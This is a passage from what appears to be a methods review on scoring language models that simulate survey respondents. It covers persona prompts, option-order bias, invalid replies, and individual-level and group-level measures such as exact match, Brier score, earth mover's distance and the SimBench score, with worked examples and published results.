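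This objection matters to anyone planning a simulation in which the model answers as one person at a time, because the verbalised distribution could score well even if the simulation would never produce those answers. It matters much less to a forecaster who only wants the percentages. Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions so that the most likely option nearly always matches the model's own answer, but this increased the average total variation distance to the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338.

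Asking the model to reason first doesn't reliably help. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that reasoning narrowed the spread of simulated answers, and Hu and colleagues found no gain from extra reasoning. In Kambhatla and colleagues' tests on OpinionQA with personas, reasoning lowered Claude 3.5's verbalised score from 91.9 to 80.3 but raised the score of a small model, OLMo-2-7B, from 68.5 to 82.9. When reasoning, Claude sometimes identified a real difference, such as men reporting more confidence in their scientific knowledge than women, and then exaggerated it. Claude 3.5 is several generations old, so current models may behave differently.

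### Correcting the predictions with human data

Kambhatla and colleagues also tried to correct the predictions afterwards. They fitted a regression that maps the percentage a model gave an option to a corrected percentage, then rescaled the results to sum to 100%. They trained it on human answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on questions left out of the training data. Alignment improved by 16.3% on average, and one to ten human response distributions were often enough training data.

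The correction also made the choice of method matter less. With personas, verbalised distributions averaged 81.1 and repeated samples 64.0 before the correction, compared with 86.2 and 84.7 after it.

However, the regression's only input is a percentage, without the question or option it belongs to. If the model's percentages contain little information, the safest correction is to return nearly the same number every time, which amounts to a uniform guess. This seems to have happened on the World Values Survey, where nine of the 15 corrected scores for prompts without demographics are exactly 80.3, from four different models. The methods' scores may therefore have converged partly because the regression discarded the models' predictions. The correction also uses human data, so a corrected score isn't comparable with the score of a model that had none.

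### Describing the group

Santurkar and colleagues describe a demographic group to the model in three formats. In QA, the prompt begins with a multiple-choice question about an attribute such as party, with the answer filled in. BIO uses a first-person statement such as "In politics today, I consider myself a Democrat", and PORTRAY tells the model to answer as if it were a Democrat. Hu and colleagues instead tell the model that it is a group of people who share certain attributes, then list those attributes. Argyle and colleagues' backstories resemble BIO but combine many attributes.

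Longer descriptions don't necessarily improve accuracy. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas based on real people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. These personas rarely beat a prompt that stated one attribute, such as "You are Male". On the General Social Survey, the single attribute gave a total variation distance of 0.151, compared with 0.169 for personas based on film reviews. One reason is that the model had to guess each person's demographics from the records, so it assigned some personas to the wrong group.

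A tester can check whether the persona helps by running the same prompt without it. Lee and colleagues found that adding a single attribute improved predictions on four of five surveys. On one of the OpinionQA surveys, it reduced the distance from 0.171 to 0.130. But saying only that the respondent was from the US reduced it to 0.139, so most of the gain didn't require knowing the group. Kambhatla and colleagues found that adding demographics raised the average verbalised score only from 80.1 to 81.1.

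*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models predict individual Americans' survey answers with and without a persona. The test used 31 World Values Survey items and up to eight attributes for each respondent. Adding the persona lowered exact-match accuracy from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and raised it from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B, but neither change was significant. Both models are small, so this is weak evidence about the best current models.

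These results don't show that models ignore personas, because on items like the gun-access one, a model could use party perfectly and still get no more individual answers right. Group-level averages can also hide the effect of personas if they include many questions on which groups agree. The matched test shows how much of its score a model would have got without being told who was answering, and it takes little enough compute to run every time.

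Giving the model examples of the group's real answers sometimes works better than a persona alone. Meister and colleagues added the group's response distributions on the five most similar questions, which helped every model except GPT-3.5 and reduced stereotyping. With only a persona, the models predicted that 25% of Democrats would be "very likely" to read a given book, when the real figure was 12%. Kambhatla and colleagues used five random examples instead, and when they added these to personas, the average verbalised score on OpinionQA fell from 83.4 to 80.1. The results may differ because Meister and colleagues chose similar questions as examples.

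### Option order and labels

A model may favour an option because of its letter or position. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tests for "A-bias", a tendency to choose whichever option is labelled A. When the results were averaged over every possible order of the options, base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

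For example, a model might put 80% of its probability on option A regardless of the question. On a yes/no item with "yes" listed first, it predicts 80% support, which might happen to be right, but only because of the option order. With the options swapped, it predicts 20% support, and the two predictions average 50%.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* that order effects went in opposite directions in different models, so no single correction works for all of them. The consistency of answers also depends on the method used to get them. Ahnert and colleagues presented options as words or letters, in the original or reversed order, and measured how well the answers agreed across these formats, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. For their larger models, agreement was 0.27 with token probabilities and 0.74 when they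 forced the model to output one valid option.

Averaging the model's answers over several option orders reduces its order bias. The orders should be ones that respondents could have seen, because order affects people's answers too. For the NRA item, this means swapping "too much" and "too little" and leaving "the right amount" last, as Pew did. Averaging over all six orders would cancel more of the model's bias but would include orders that no respondent saw.

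### Refusals and unusable replies

Some replies contain no valid answer. The smaller Llama models that Kambhatla and colleagues tested often refused to play a member of a particular group or answered in the wrong format. A tester should record these failures separately from predictions that a person would choose "Refused".

Researchers handle invalid replies differently. Hu and colleagues retried up to five times and eventually got a valid reply from every model. Kambhatla and colleagues discarded invalid replies. Ahnert and colleagues counted them as wrong when scoring predictions for individuals, but when scoring predictions for groups they excluded any setup in which more than 10% of replies were invalid. If a model gives a usable answer for 80% of respondents and is right about 45% of those, its accuracy is 45% if the tester drops the unusable answers and 36% if the tester counts them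 as wrong.

Dropping answers can also distort a group-level prediction. Suppose a tester simulates 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats, and the model correctly predicts that 20% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats support a policy, so overall support should be 50%. If the model refuses to answer for 20 of the Republicans, and 20% of the other 30 support the policy, the tally is 46 supporters out of 80, or 57.5%. Weighting each party back to half the sample fixes this, unless the refusals depend on the answer the model would have given.

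### A score belongs to a model and a method

In Meister and colleagues' results, GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 with verbalised distributions (0.229 against 0.291, where lower is better) but loses with token probabilities (0.550 against 0.455). Neither ranking is a mistake, but a table that listed only the models' names would hide why they differ. A published score should name the elicitation method along with the model, and give the exact prompt, the option orders, the number of samples and the rule for invalid replies. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a new model predicts people better or was just tested with a better method.

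## Scoring predictions of individual answers

Testers score an individual-level prediction by comparing it with the one answer the respondent gave. The same predictions can score 39% if only exact matches count but 75% if near misses also earn credit.

### Exact match

*Exact-match accuracy* is the share of respondents whose chosen option the model named. Wang and colleagues, who use it as SocioBench's only measure, write it as

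$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the real answer, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted one, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose 40% of a group strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree, and the model is told only that the respondents belong to this group. If it predicts option $k$ for a randomly chosen share $p_k$ of them, and a share $q_k$ chose that option, its expected accuracy is $\sum_k p_k q_k$. This is a weighted average of the four percentages, so it can't exceed 40%, and it reaches 40% only if the model predicts "strongly agree" for everyone.

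Suppose a group's answers to a four-option question split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that draws its answers in exactly these proportions has an expected accuracy of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 30%. Random guessing gets 25%, and giving everyone the most common answer gets 40%. Exact match therefore scores a model higher for giving everyone in a group the same answer than for reproducing the group's spread of answers. More information about each person raises the achievable accuracy, but giving the same answer to everyone with the same profile still scores highest.

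The *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, can therefore change the score by itself. If the model's probabilities in this example are exactly right, it scores 30% at a temperature of 1, 33% at 0.5 and 40% at 0, where it always picks the most likely option. Wang and colleagues used 0.5.

*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports this trade-off for 100 respondents to the World Values Survey. The researchers had models write out several possible opinions for each of a person's attributes before choosing an answer. On questions about gender, this brought GPT-4o-mini's answers closer to the real distribution (the earth mover's distance fell from 0.56 to 0.47), but exact-match accuracy fell from 40% to 30%. Llama 4, however, improved on both measures.

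Exact match can also miss an improvement. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted 58.7% of General Social Survey answers correctly when asked for one answer, and 58.3% when asked for probabilities and scored on the option it rated most likely. But the probabilities matched the population's answers far better than the single answers did, with a divergence of 0.011 instead of 0.090 (0 means identical distributions).

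### Results on SocioBench

The 14 models that Wang and colleagues tested on SocioBench had average accuracies from 33.4% to 38.5%, where random guessing gets 22.1%. Larger models did somewhat better, with Qwen2.5 rising from 33.4% at 7 billion parameters to 37.2% at 72 billion. Letting two Qwen3 models reason before answering added less than one percentage point. These models are now old, but the 40.41% reported in *General Decision Models* is only slightly higher.

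Wang and colleagues also found that most models concentrated their answers on a few options even more than people did. Llama-3.3-70B did this the most, and its accuracy of 38.4% was almost the highest. Qwen3-32B spread its answers more evenly and had an accuracy of 35.7%. Two models don't establish a pattern, but this is what you would expect from a measure that rewards choosing the common answer.

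Differences in scores between subjects partly reflect how many options the questions have. The best score was 44.3% on citizenship and 36.2% on health, a gap Wang and colleagues attribute to uneven training data. But random guessing gets 25.9% on citizenship and 21.2% on health because the numbers of options differ, which accounts for more than half of the gap. The best model's margin over random guessing is larger on religion (20.4 points) than on citizenship (18.4 points).

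A similar problem affects comparisons between groups of people. The models were less accurate for African respondents than for Europeans or North Americans, which could mean that they have learned less about Africans or that the African respondents disagreed more with each other. If one group's answers split 60/20/10/10 and another's split 40/30/20/10, a model that predicts both distributions perfectly can get 60% of individual answers right in the first group but only 40% in the second.

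More recent work has tried to raise the scores by training models on survey answers. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, compared several methods on SocioBench data. One was LoRA, a cheap form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights. Their own method, PARADE, trains a separate set of weights for each attribute value, such as "female" or a particular country, and adds together the sets that apply to a respondent. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

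| Method | Exact match | Earth mover's distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the respondent | 32.0% | 0.290 |
| Persona prompt | 34.6% | 0.216 |
| LoRA | 37.3% | 0.262 |
| PARADE | 38.0% | 0.189 |

Compared with a persona prompt, ordinary LoRA training got more individual answers right but made the simulated groups less realistic. PARADE improved both, although it beat LoRA by less than a point in exact match. With another model, Ministral-3-8B, the method with the most realistic distributions had an accuracy of 34.2%, compared with 38.7% for the most accurate method. Cao and colleagues used their own data split and eight attributes per person, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

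### Merging options and giving partial credit

Exact match treats "agree" as completely wrong for someone who strongly agrees. There are two common ways to soften this.

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, report *collapsed accuracy*, which merges neighbouring options into two broad answers. For example, "very likely" and "somewhat likely" become "likely". A prediction counts as correct if it matches the person's broad answer, even if it gets the strength of their opinion wrong.

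*Normalised accuracy* keeps all the options but gives partial credit. With the $K$ options numbered in order, the score for one answer is

$$1 - \frac{|\hat y - y|}{K-1}$$

A prediction one step from the true answer on a four-option item scores two thirds of a point. The *mean absolute error*, the average of $|\hat y - y|$, also favors closer predictions, but it is measured in scale steps, which makes it hard to compare across surveys. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a mean absolute error of 0.60 on the General Social Survey and 1.84 on the World Values Survey, but the World Values Survey has much longer scales.

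Applied to the group that splits 40/30/20/10, these measures give:

| Prediction | Exact match | Collapsed accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strongly agree" for everyone | 40% | 70% | 67% |
| "Agree" for everyone | 30% | 70% | 73% |
| Answers drawn in the group's proportions | 30% | 58% | 64% |
| Random guesses | 25% | 50% | 58% |

Partial credit raises every figure, although the predictions in each row are the same. A result of 70% here takes no more knowledge of the respondents than one of 40%. Partial credit also still penalizes a model for reproducing the real spread of answers. The best constant answer is now the median option instead of the most common one, so a model can gain by avoiding the extremes.

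The increases in published results are about as large. In Yu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on political questions was 41% with all options and 73% with two. On SocioBench, PARADE's best exact-match accuracy was 38.8%, and the normalised accuracy of the same predictions was 74.6%. Merging options is reasonable if you only need to know which side someone is on, but the baseline for random guessing is then about 50%, not 25%.

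*Item-Mean Surrogates* shows how little a high accuracy score can mean. GPT-4.1, given a full description of each person, had a normalised accuracy of 75.8%, slightly less than predicting each item's average answer for everyone. The paper's main measure is the squared correlation after subtracting each item's average, so a model must predict who will be above or below those averages to score well. GPT-4.1 scored only 4.44% on this measure, but the score did reflect real information about the respondents, since it fell to at most 0.036% when the researchers swapped the predictions between participants.

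A realistic spread doesn't guarantee a good result on this measure either. Further training on participants' earlier answers widened the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the question-specific differences between people that it predicted fell from 4.31% to 1.71% of the total variance.

Other studies use the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities for each option. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of that option that were right, and recall is the share of people who chose the option whom the model identified. F1 is their harmonic mean:

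$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 averages the options' F1 scores equally, while weighted F1 gives more weight to options that more people chose. Both penalise a model for never naming the less common options. In the 40/30/20/10 example, naming "strongly agree" for everyone gets a weighted F1 of only 23%, random guessing gets 26%, and drawing answers in the right proportions gets 30%. Exact match instead ranks naming "strongly agree" for everyone highest of the three.

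Exact match and weighted F1 can therefore give quite different results. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. With 34 background facts about each person, GPT-5.4's exact match rose from 47.8% to 50.7%, while its weighted F1 rose from 30.6% to 39.2%. Without those facts, the model probably relied on the most common answers, which lowers exact match only a little but lowers F1 a lot.

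### Scoring the probabilities

A single predicted answer doesn't show the model's confidence. If the model gives a probability for each option, as in a verbalised distribution, testers can score those probabilities against each person's answer.

The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures how well a model ranks people by how likely they are to give a particular answer. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who gave the answer has a higher predicted chance of giving it than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC works with two options, so testers first have to reduce longer scales to two categories, such as "a great deal" and everything else.

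On the gun-access item, with equal numbers from each party, a model that ignores party has an AUC of 0.5. A model that correctly gives every Democrat a 43% chance of answering "a great deal" and every Republican 15% has an AUC of 0.67. Both models score 71% on exact match, because the best guess is the same for both parties. AUC depends only on how a model ranks respondents, so a model that gives Democrats 90% and Republicans 80% also has an AUC of 0.67, even though both percentages are far too high.

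AUC also depends on whether testers calculate it separately for each question or pool the answers. Suppose 90% of people agree with one statement and 10% agree with another. A model that predicts these same two percentages for every respondent has an AUC of 0.5 on each question, but 0.90 when the answers to both are pooled. A high pooled AUC may therefore show only that the model can predict which statements are popular.

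An AUC can also measure something other than how well survey answers were predicted. Jia and colleagues report AUCs of 0.70 to 0.82 for how well a separate statistical model could predict whether the simulated answer would be right.

The *log score*, or log loss, is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. The *Brier score* adds up the squared errors over all options:

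$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2$$

where $o_k$ is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the rest. Lower is better for both. Averaged over the group in the example, they are:

| Predicted probabilities | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.28 | 0.70 |
| 25% each | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.78 | 1.15 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | Infinite | 1.20 |

Under the Brier and log scores, the predictor that gives the true percentages does best, and the one that is certain of the most common answer does worst. Both are *proper scoring rules*, so a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimates. Both scores also improve when a predictor uses relevant information about the person. On the gun-access item, using the person's party lowers the Brier score from 0.41 to 0.37 and the log score from 0.60 to 0.55 (lower is better),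 while exact match stays the same.

The log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Models often write "0%" for an unpopular option, and if even one person chose it, the average log score is infinite. Testers avoid this by setting a minimum probability, but the choice of minimum then affects the result. An answer that the model gave 0% scores 4.6 if the minimum is 1% and 9.2 if it is 0.01%. The Brier score for one answer cannot exceed 2, so it is easier to use with percentages that models write out.

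Few benchmarks report log scores or Brier scores. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports both. On the General Social Survey, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a log score of 0.84 and a Brier score of 0.52, compared with 1.03 and 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B. These scores also depend on the number of answer options. A uniform guess has a Brier score of 0.75 with four options and 0.90 with ten.

### Demographics or earlier answers

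Several studies have used these measures to test what a model needs to know about someone to predict their answers. Hwang and colleagues noticed that people with the same recorded demographics often disagreed, with typical agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an early comparison using OpinionQA and text-davinci-003, they sampled 100 respondents for each of 15 topics, set aside a fifth of each person's answers as past opinions, and had the model predict the rest.

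*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used votes by 5,775 members of the debating website Debate.org. Nine fairly small models were given the oldest 80% of each person's stances and predicted whether the person agreed or disagreed in the rest. Jia and colleagues split their Dutch data by time similarly, and had GPT-5.4 summarise each person's earlier answers before adding the most relevant ones to the prompt.

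| Study and measure | No personal information | Demographics | Earlier answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, exact match | 43% | 47% | 52% | 54% |
| Malone and colleagues, macro F1 | 50.5% | 56.0% | 56.5% | 57.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, exact match (GPT-5.4) | 47.8% | 50.7% | — | 53.1% |
| *Item-Mean Surrogates*, variance explained (GPT-4.1) | 0.10% | 2.19% | — | 4.44% |

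Earlier answers usually help models at least as much as demographics do, and having both usually helps most, but the gains are modest. Even with both, the models in the first three rows scored only 5 to 11 points higher than with no personal information.

Accuracy depends on how closely a person's earlier answers relate to the new question. Hwang and colleagues found that the model was 54% accurate when given demographics and the eight most relevant opinions, compared with 51% when given up to 16 opinions regardless of relevance. On questions about guns, demographics raised accuracy from 40% to 51%, and adding relevant opinions raised it to 63%. On questions about automation, adding relevant opinions lowered accuracy from 49% to 48%.

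Past answers can also mislead the model. One respondent, a Black Democrat, had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. Given that answer, the model wrongly predicted that they would say "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" did not describe them well either. It had predicted correctly when given only the respondent's demographics.

In another dataset, *Item-Mean Surrogates* found that the model's question-specific predictions accounted for 13.4% of the variance between people on ten policy questions, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. In both cases, the personas contained the respondents' earlier survey records.

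In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains. They tested Qwen3-14B on a survey of Europeans over 50, giving it either seven demographic attributes or those attributes and the rest of the person's answers, about 175 in all. The additional answers raised weighted F1 from 0.30 to 0.45 for people's ratings of their own health, and from 0.28 to 0.67 for how often they needed help reading medical instructions. For willingness to take financial risks, the score rose only from 0.53 to 0.60.

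Garzón and colleagues removed only the target question from the prompt and left in closely related ones, which they acknowledge may have helped the predictions. For example, someone's other answers about their health are strong clues to how they rate it. Malone and colleagues removed earlier statements that were nearly the same as the one to predict, which may partly explain their smaller gains. Neither choice is wrong, but Garzón and colleagues' task is closer to filling in a missing answer in a completed questionnaire than to predicting opinions on a new subject.

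Malone and colleagues also found that demographics mattered more for politics and religion, while earlier stances mattered more for subjects like cars and travel. But their demographic profiles included labels such as "Libertarian" and "Agnostic", which are themselves opinions, so it isn't surprising that they predict political and religious beliefs. Age, sex and education alone would probably predict these beliefs less well than this result suggests. The demographics behind Hwang and colleagues' figure of 47% also include party and ideology.

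### Answers that fit together

All the measures so far score one answer at a time. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that a high score on them doesn't show whether the simulated answers fit together as a real person's do.

Exact match on each question doesn't measure whether a model captures how opinions go together. Suppose everyone either supports both of two gun laws or opposes both, and a model predicts each person's answers with 80% accuracy on each question. If it is wrong about the same people both times, every simulated respondent still supports both laws or opposes both. If it is wrong about different people, 40% of the simulated respondents support one law and oppose the other, which no real respondent does. Exact match is 80% in both cases, but a researcher studying the relationship between opinions would get a badly wrong result in the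 second.

Jia and colleagues tested for this by grouping the real respondents by similar answers, doing the same with the simulated ones, and comparing the two groupings. Their measure of agreement is 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match. GPT-5.4 scored 0.000 with every type of persona, including the type that gave it 53.1% accuracy on individual answers. The best of the 12 combinations of model and persona type scored 0.133.

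## Scoring predictions of group distributions

A group-level prediction gives a percentage for each answer option, and testers score it by how far those percentages are from the group's real ones. In the example from the last section, 40% of a group strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree. A model that predicts 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% can score 0.93, 0.90 or 0.50 out of 1, depending on the measure.

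### Total variation distance

The simplest measure is the *total variation distance*. With $p_k$ for the real share of option $k$ and $q_k$ for the predicted share, it is

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The example prediction is 10 points too high on "strongly agree" and 10 points too low on "disagree", so the distance is 0.10. This is the share of the group whose answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. Subtracting it from one gives a score of 0.90.

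Because the distance ignores the order of the options, a prediction that wrongly moves 10% of the group from "disagree" to "strongly agree" gets the same score as one that wrongly moves 10% from "agree" to "strongly agree".

### Earth mover's distance and the alignment score

The *earth mover's distance* also counts how far the answers have to move. For options in order, you can calculate it from the cumulative shares $F(k)$, the share of people who chose option $k$ or any option before it:

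$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

In the example, the real cumulative shares are 40%, 70% and 90%, and the predicted ones are 50%, 80% and 90%. The gaps add up to 0.20 scale steps, the same as moving 10% of the group two steps, from "disagree" to "strongly agree".

Santurkar and colleagues turned this distance into the *alignment score* used for OpinionQA. For one question with $N$ options, the score is

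$$1 - \frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

and they average it over all questions. The example prediction gets 1 − 0.20/3, or 0.93.

The alignment score takes the order of the options into account because most survey answers form a scale. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal". One model predicts that they will all say "a fair amount", and another predicts that they will all say "not at all". Total variation distance is 1 for both models, although the first is nearly right. On a four-option scale, the alignment score is 0.67 for the first and 0 for the second.

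Dividing by $N-1$ assumes that adjacent options are one unit apart. If a tester gives "too little" the value 1, "the right amount" 1.5 and "too much" 2, the scale is one unit long. Dividing by $N-1 = 2$ would then halve every error, so it is safer to divide by the actual length of the scale.

### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Two other common measures come from information theory. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is

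$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL divergence is closely related to the log score. In the last section, a uniform guess had an average log score of 1.39 for this group, and the true percentages had 1.28. The difference, 0.11, is the KL divergence of the uniform guess from the true percentages.

Like the log score, KL divergence is infinite if the model gives 0% to an option that anyone chose. It also changes when you swap the two distributions. If a model predicts "strongly agree" for everyone, $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite but $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is only 0.92. Papers use both directions, so readers need to check which one a reported value uses.

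The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. It can make errors look small because it shrinks roughly with the square of the error. The example prediction has a divergence of 0.016. If the model halved its error by predicting 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, the divergence would fall to 0.004. Some software returns the square root instead, which is much larger (0.13 for the example prediction).

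### When the measures disagree

The table lists the scores of several predictions for the 40/30/20/10 group. The last column is the SimBench score, which compares the model's total variation distance with that of a uniform guess.

| Prediction | Alignment | 1 − TVD | JSD (lower is better) | KL (lower is better) | SimBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/10/10 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.016 | 0.049 | 50 |
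| 25/45/20/10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.023 | 0.066 | 25 |
| 30/30/20/20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 50 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.106 | 0 |
| 100/0/0/0 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.396 | Infinite | −200 |

Alignment and total variation rank the second and third predictions in opposite orders. The second, 25/45/20/10, misplaces 15% of the group by one step. The third, 30/30/20/20, misplaces 10% of the group, but puts them at the opposite end of the scale.

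Which prediction is better depends on what it is for. The second is better for estimating how many people are on each side, because it correctly puts the share who agree or strongly agree at 70%, while the third puts it at 60%. A campaign looking for strong supporters would do better with the third, because its figure of 30% for "strongly agree" is closer than the second's to the true 40%.

The uniform guess has an alignment score of 0.83 without using any information about the question or the group, so a score of 0.8 is much less impressive than it sounds. A uniform guess can never score below 0.5 on an evenly spaced scale, because even if everybody chose the option at one end, the guess would be wrong by half the length of the scale on average.

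### OpinionQA's original scores

This matters a lot for the first OpinionQA results. Santurkar and colleagues compared each model's default answers, with no persona in the prompt, with those of people of different political ideologies. Here are the alignment scores for two OpenAI models from their table, ada, with 350 million parameters, and text-davinci-003, with 175 billion:

| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
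|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |

Both models are obsolete, but the table is still useful for learning to interpret these scores. Ada, a tiny model, scored better than a far more capable one for every ideological group. This is more likely because ada spread its probability more evenly than because it represented the groups better.

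Because text-davinci-003 typically put nearly all its probability on one option, it was bound to score badly whenever people disagreed. For the 40/30/20/10 group, even putting all the probability on "agree", the best single option, scores lower than a uniform guess.

Flat predictions could probably account for nearly all of ada's score. Suh and colleagues scored a uniform guess on the 500 OpinionQA questions and 22 groups that Santurkar and colleagues had used to test imitation. Its average earth mover's distance was 0.178. This seems to be a fraction of the scale's length rather than a number of steps, so it corresponds to an alignment score of about 0.82.

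On those questions, when the models are given personas, ada's scores average about 0.84 over the 22 groups and text-davinci-003's about 0.75. Both averages are inflated because Santurkar and colleagues tried three persona formats and kept the highest-scoring one for each question, which requires knowing the human answers.

Santurkar and colleagues also ran a check with the answer options shuffled. The four base models then scored between 0.804 and 0.814 against the whole US sample, although the largest had about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the scores had measured knowledge of public opinion, size would probably have made more of a difference.

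*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tests this explanation. It first compares 43 models with US census data on 25 questions, using KL divergence because the answer options for most of the questions have no natural order. When averaged over option orders, every model's answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to the census answers. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to the census, but they were closer to the census than to uniform on only six questions.

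The paper then repeats the analysis on the Pew surveys in OpinionQA, using the alignment score. The models again seem best aligned with the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. A uniform guess illustrates why, since it scores 0.83 for the 40/30/20/10 group but 0.73 for a group that splits 60/20/10/10.

Differences in how evenly groups' answers are spread account for some of OpinionQA's best-known findings. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models best represented moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics, and that all the models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In the Pew data, the best-represented groups had the most evenly spread answers within their demographic categories, and the two poorly represented groups had the least evenly spread. The low scores for people over 65 may therefore only mean that they agreed with each other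 more.

text-davinci-003's predictions weren't flat, so flatness can't explain the differences between groups in its column. It scored higher with liberals than with conservatives, but *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* suggests that the apparent shift of such models towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could come from biases in how they respond to the order and labels of the answer options.

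### The SimBench score

Hu and colleagues removed the credit for a uniform guess from the score itself. With $U$ for the uniform distribution, they define the SimBench score as

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The prediction 50/30/10/10 has a distance of 0.10, half the uniform guess's 0.20, so it scores 50.

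SimBench uses total variation distance because it is symmetric, has a maximum of 1 and stays finite when a model writes "0%" for an option. Option order isn't among the stated reasons, but a measure based on order would have been awkward because many of SimBench's items aren't opinion questions, and their options often have no natural order. On an ordinary attitude scale, however, total variation distance gives no extra credit for a near miss.

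They also checked whether Jensen–Shannon divergence would have given different results. The two measures had a correlation of 0.92, so the choice made little difference. But neither measure accounts for the order of the answer options, so the check doesn't show how the models would compare on earth mover's distance, which does.

Under this formula, a small error can produce a very low score when people's answers are nearly uniform. If the answers split 26/25/25/24, the uniform guess has a distance of 0.01. A model that predicts 30/25/25/20 has a distance of 0.04, so it scores −300. Hu and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the uniform guess's distance over each dataset before dividing.

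The best of the 45 models they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, and ten models scored below zero, the lowest −21.36. (Scores also varied a lot with the type of item and the size of the model.)

A score of 40.80 means that the model's error was about 59% of a uniform guess's error, not that the model got 41% of answers right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average total variation distance was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for a uniform guess. At a distance of 0.191, about 19 of every 100 predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution.

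Hu and colleagues also say that a score of 40.80 means the model's predictions are, on average, closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one. This doesn't follow, because the score doesn't use the distance from the model's predictions to the uniform distribution. It uses only the distances from the human distribution to the model's predictions and to the uniform distribution.

For example, say people split 80/20 on a yes/no question and the model predicts 100/0. The model is off by 0.20 and a uniform guess by 0.30, so the score is 33. The prediction is closer to the human split than to uniform, which is 0.50 away. A prediction of 60/40 also scores 33, but it is closer to uniform. A prediction that scores above 50 on an item must be closer to the human split, but one with a lower positive score could be closer to either.

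The raw distances for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the uniform guess give a ratio of 55%, not 59%, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages. Suppose a uniform guess is off by 0.40 on one dataset and 0.05 on another, and a model is off by 0.10 on both. The model scores 75 and −100, which average to −12.5, even though its average error is less than half that of the uniform guess.

Gemma-3-4B-PT, a small Google model, had a SimBench score of −0.65 even though its average distance was lower than the uniform guess's on both of SimBench's test sets (0.334 against 0.335, and 0.341 against 0.362). A score slightly below zero is therefore weak evidence that a model is worse than guessing. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's score of −21.36 and average distance of 0.404 leave little doubt that it is worse.

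### How much fine-tuning helps

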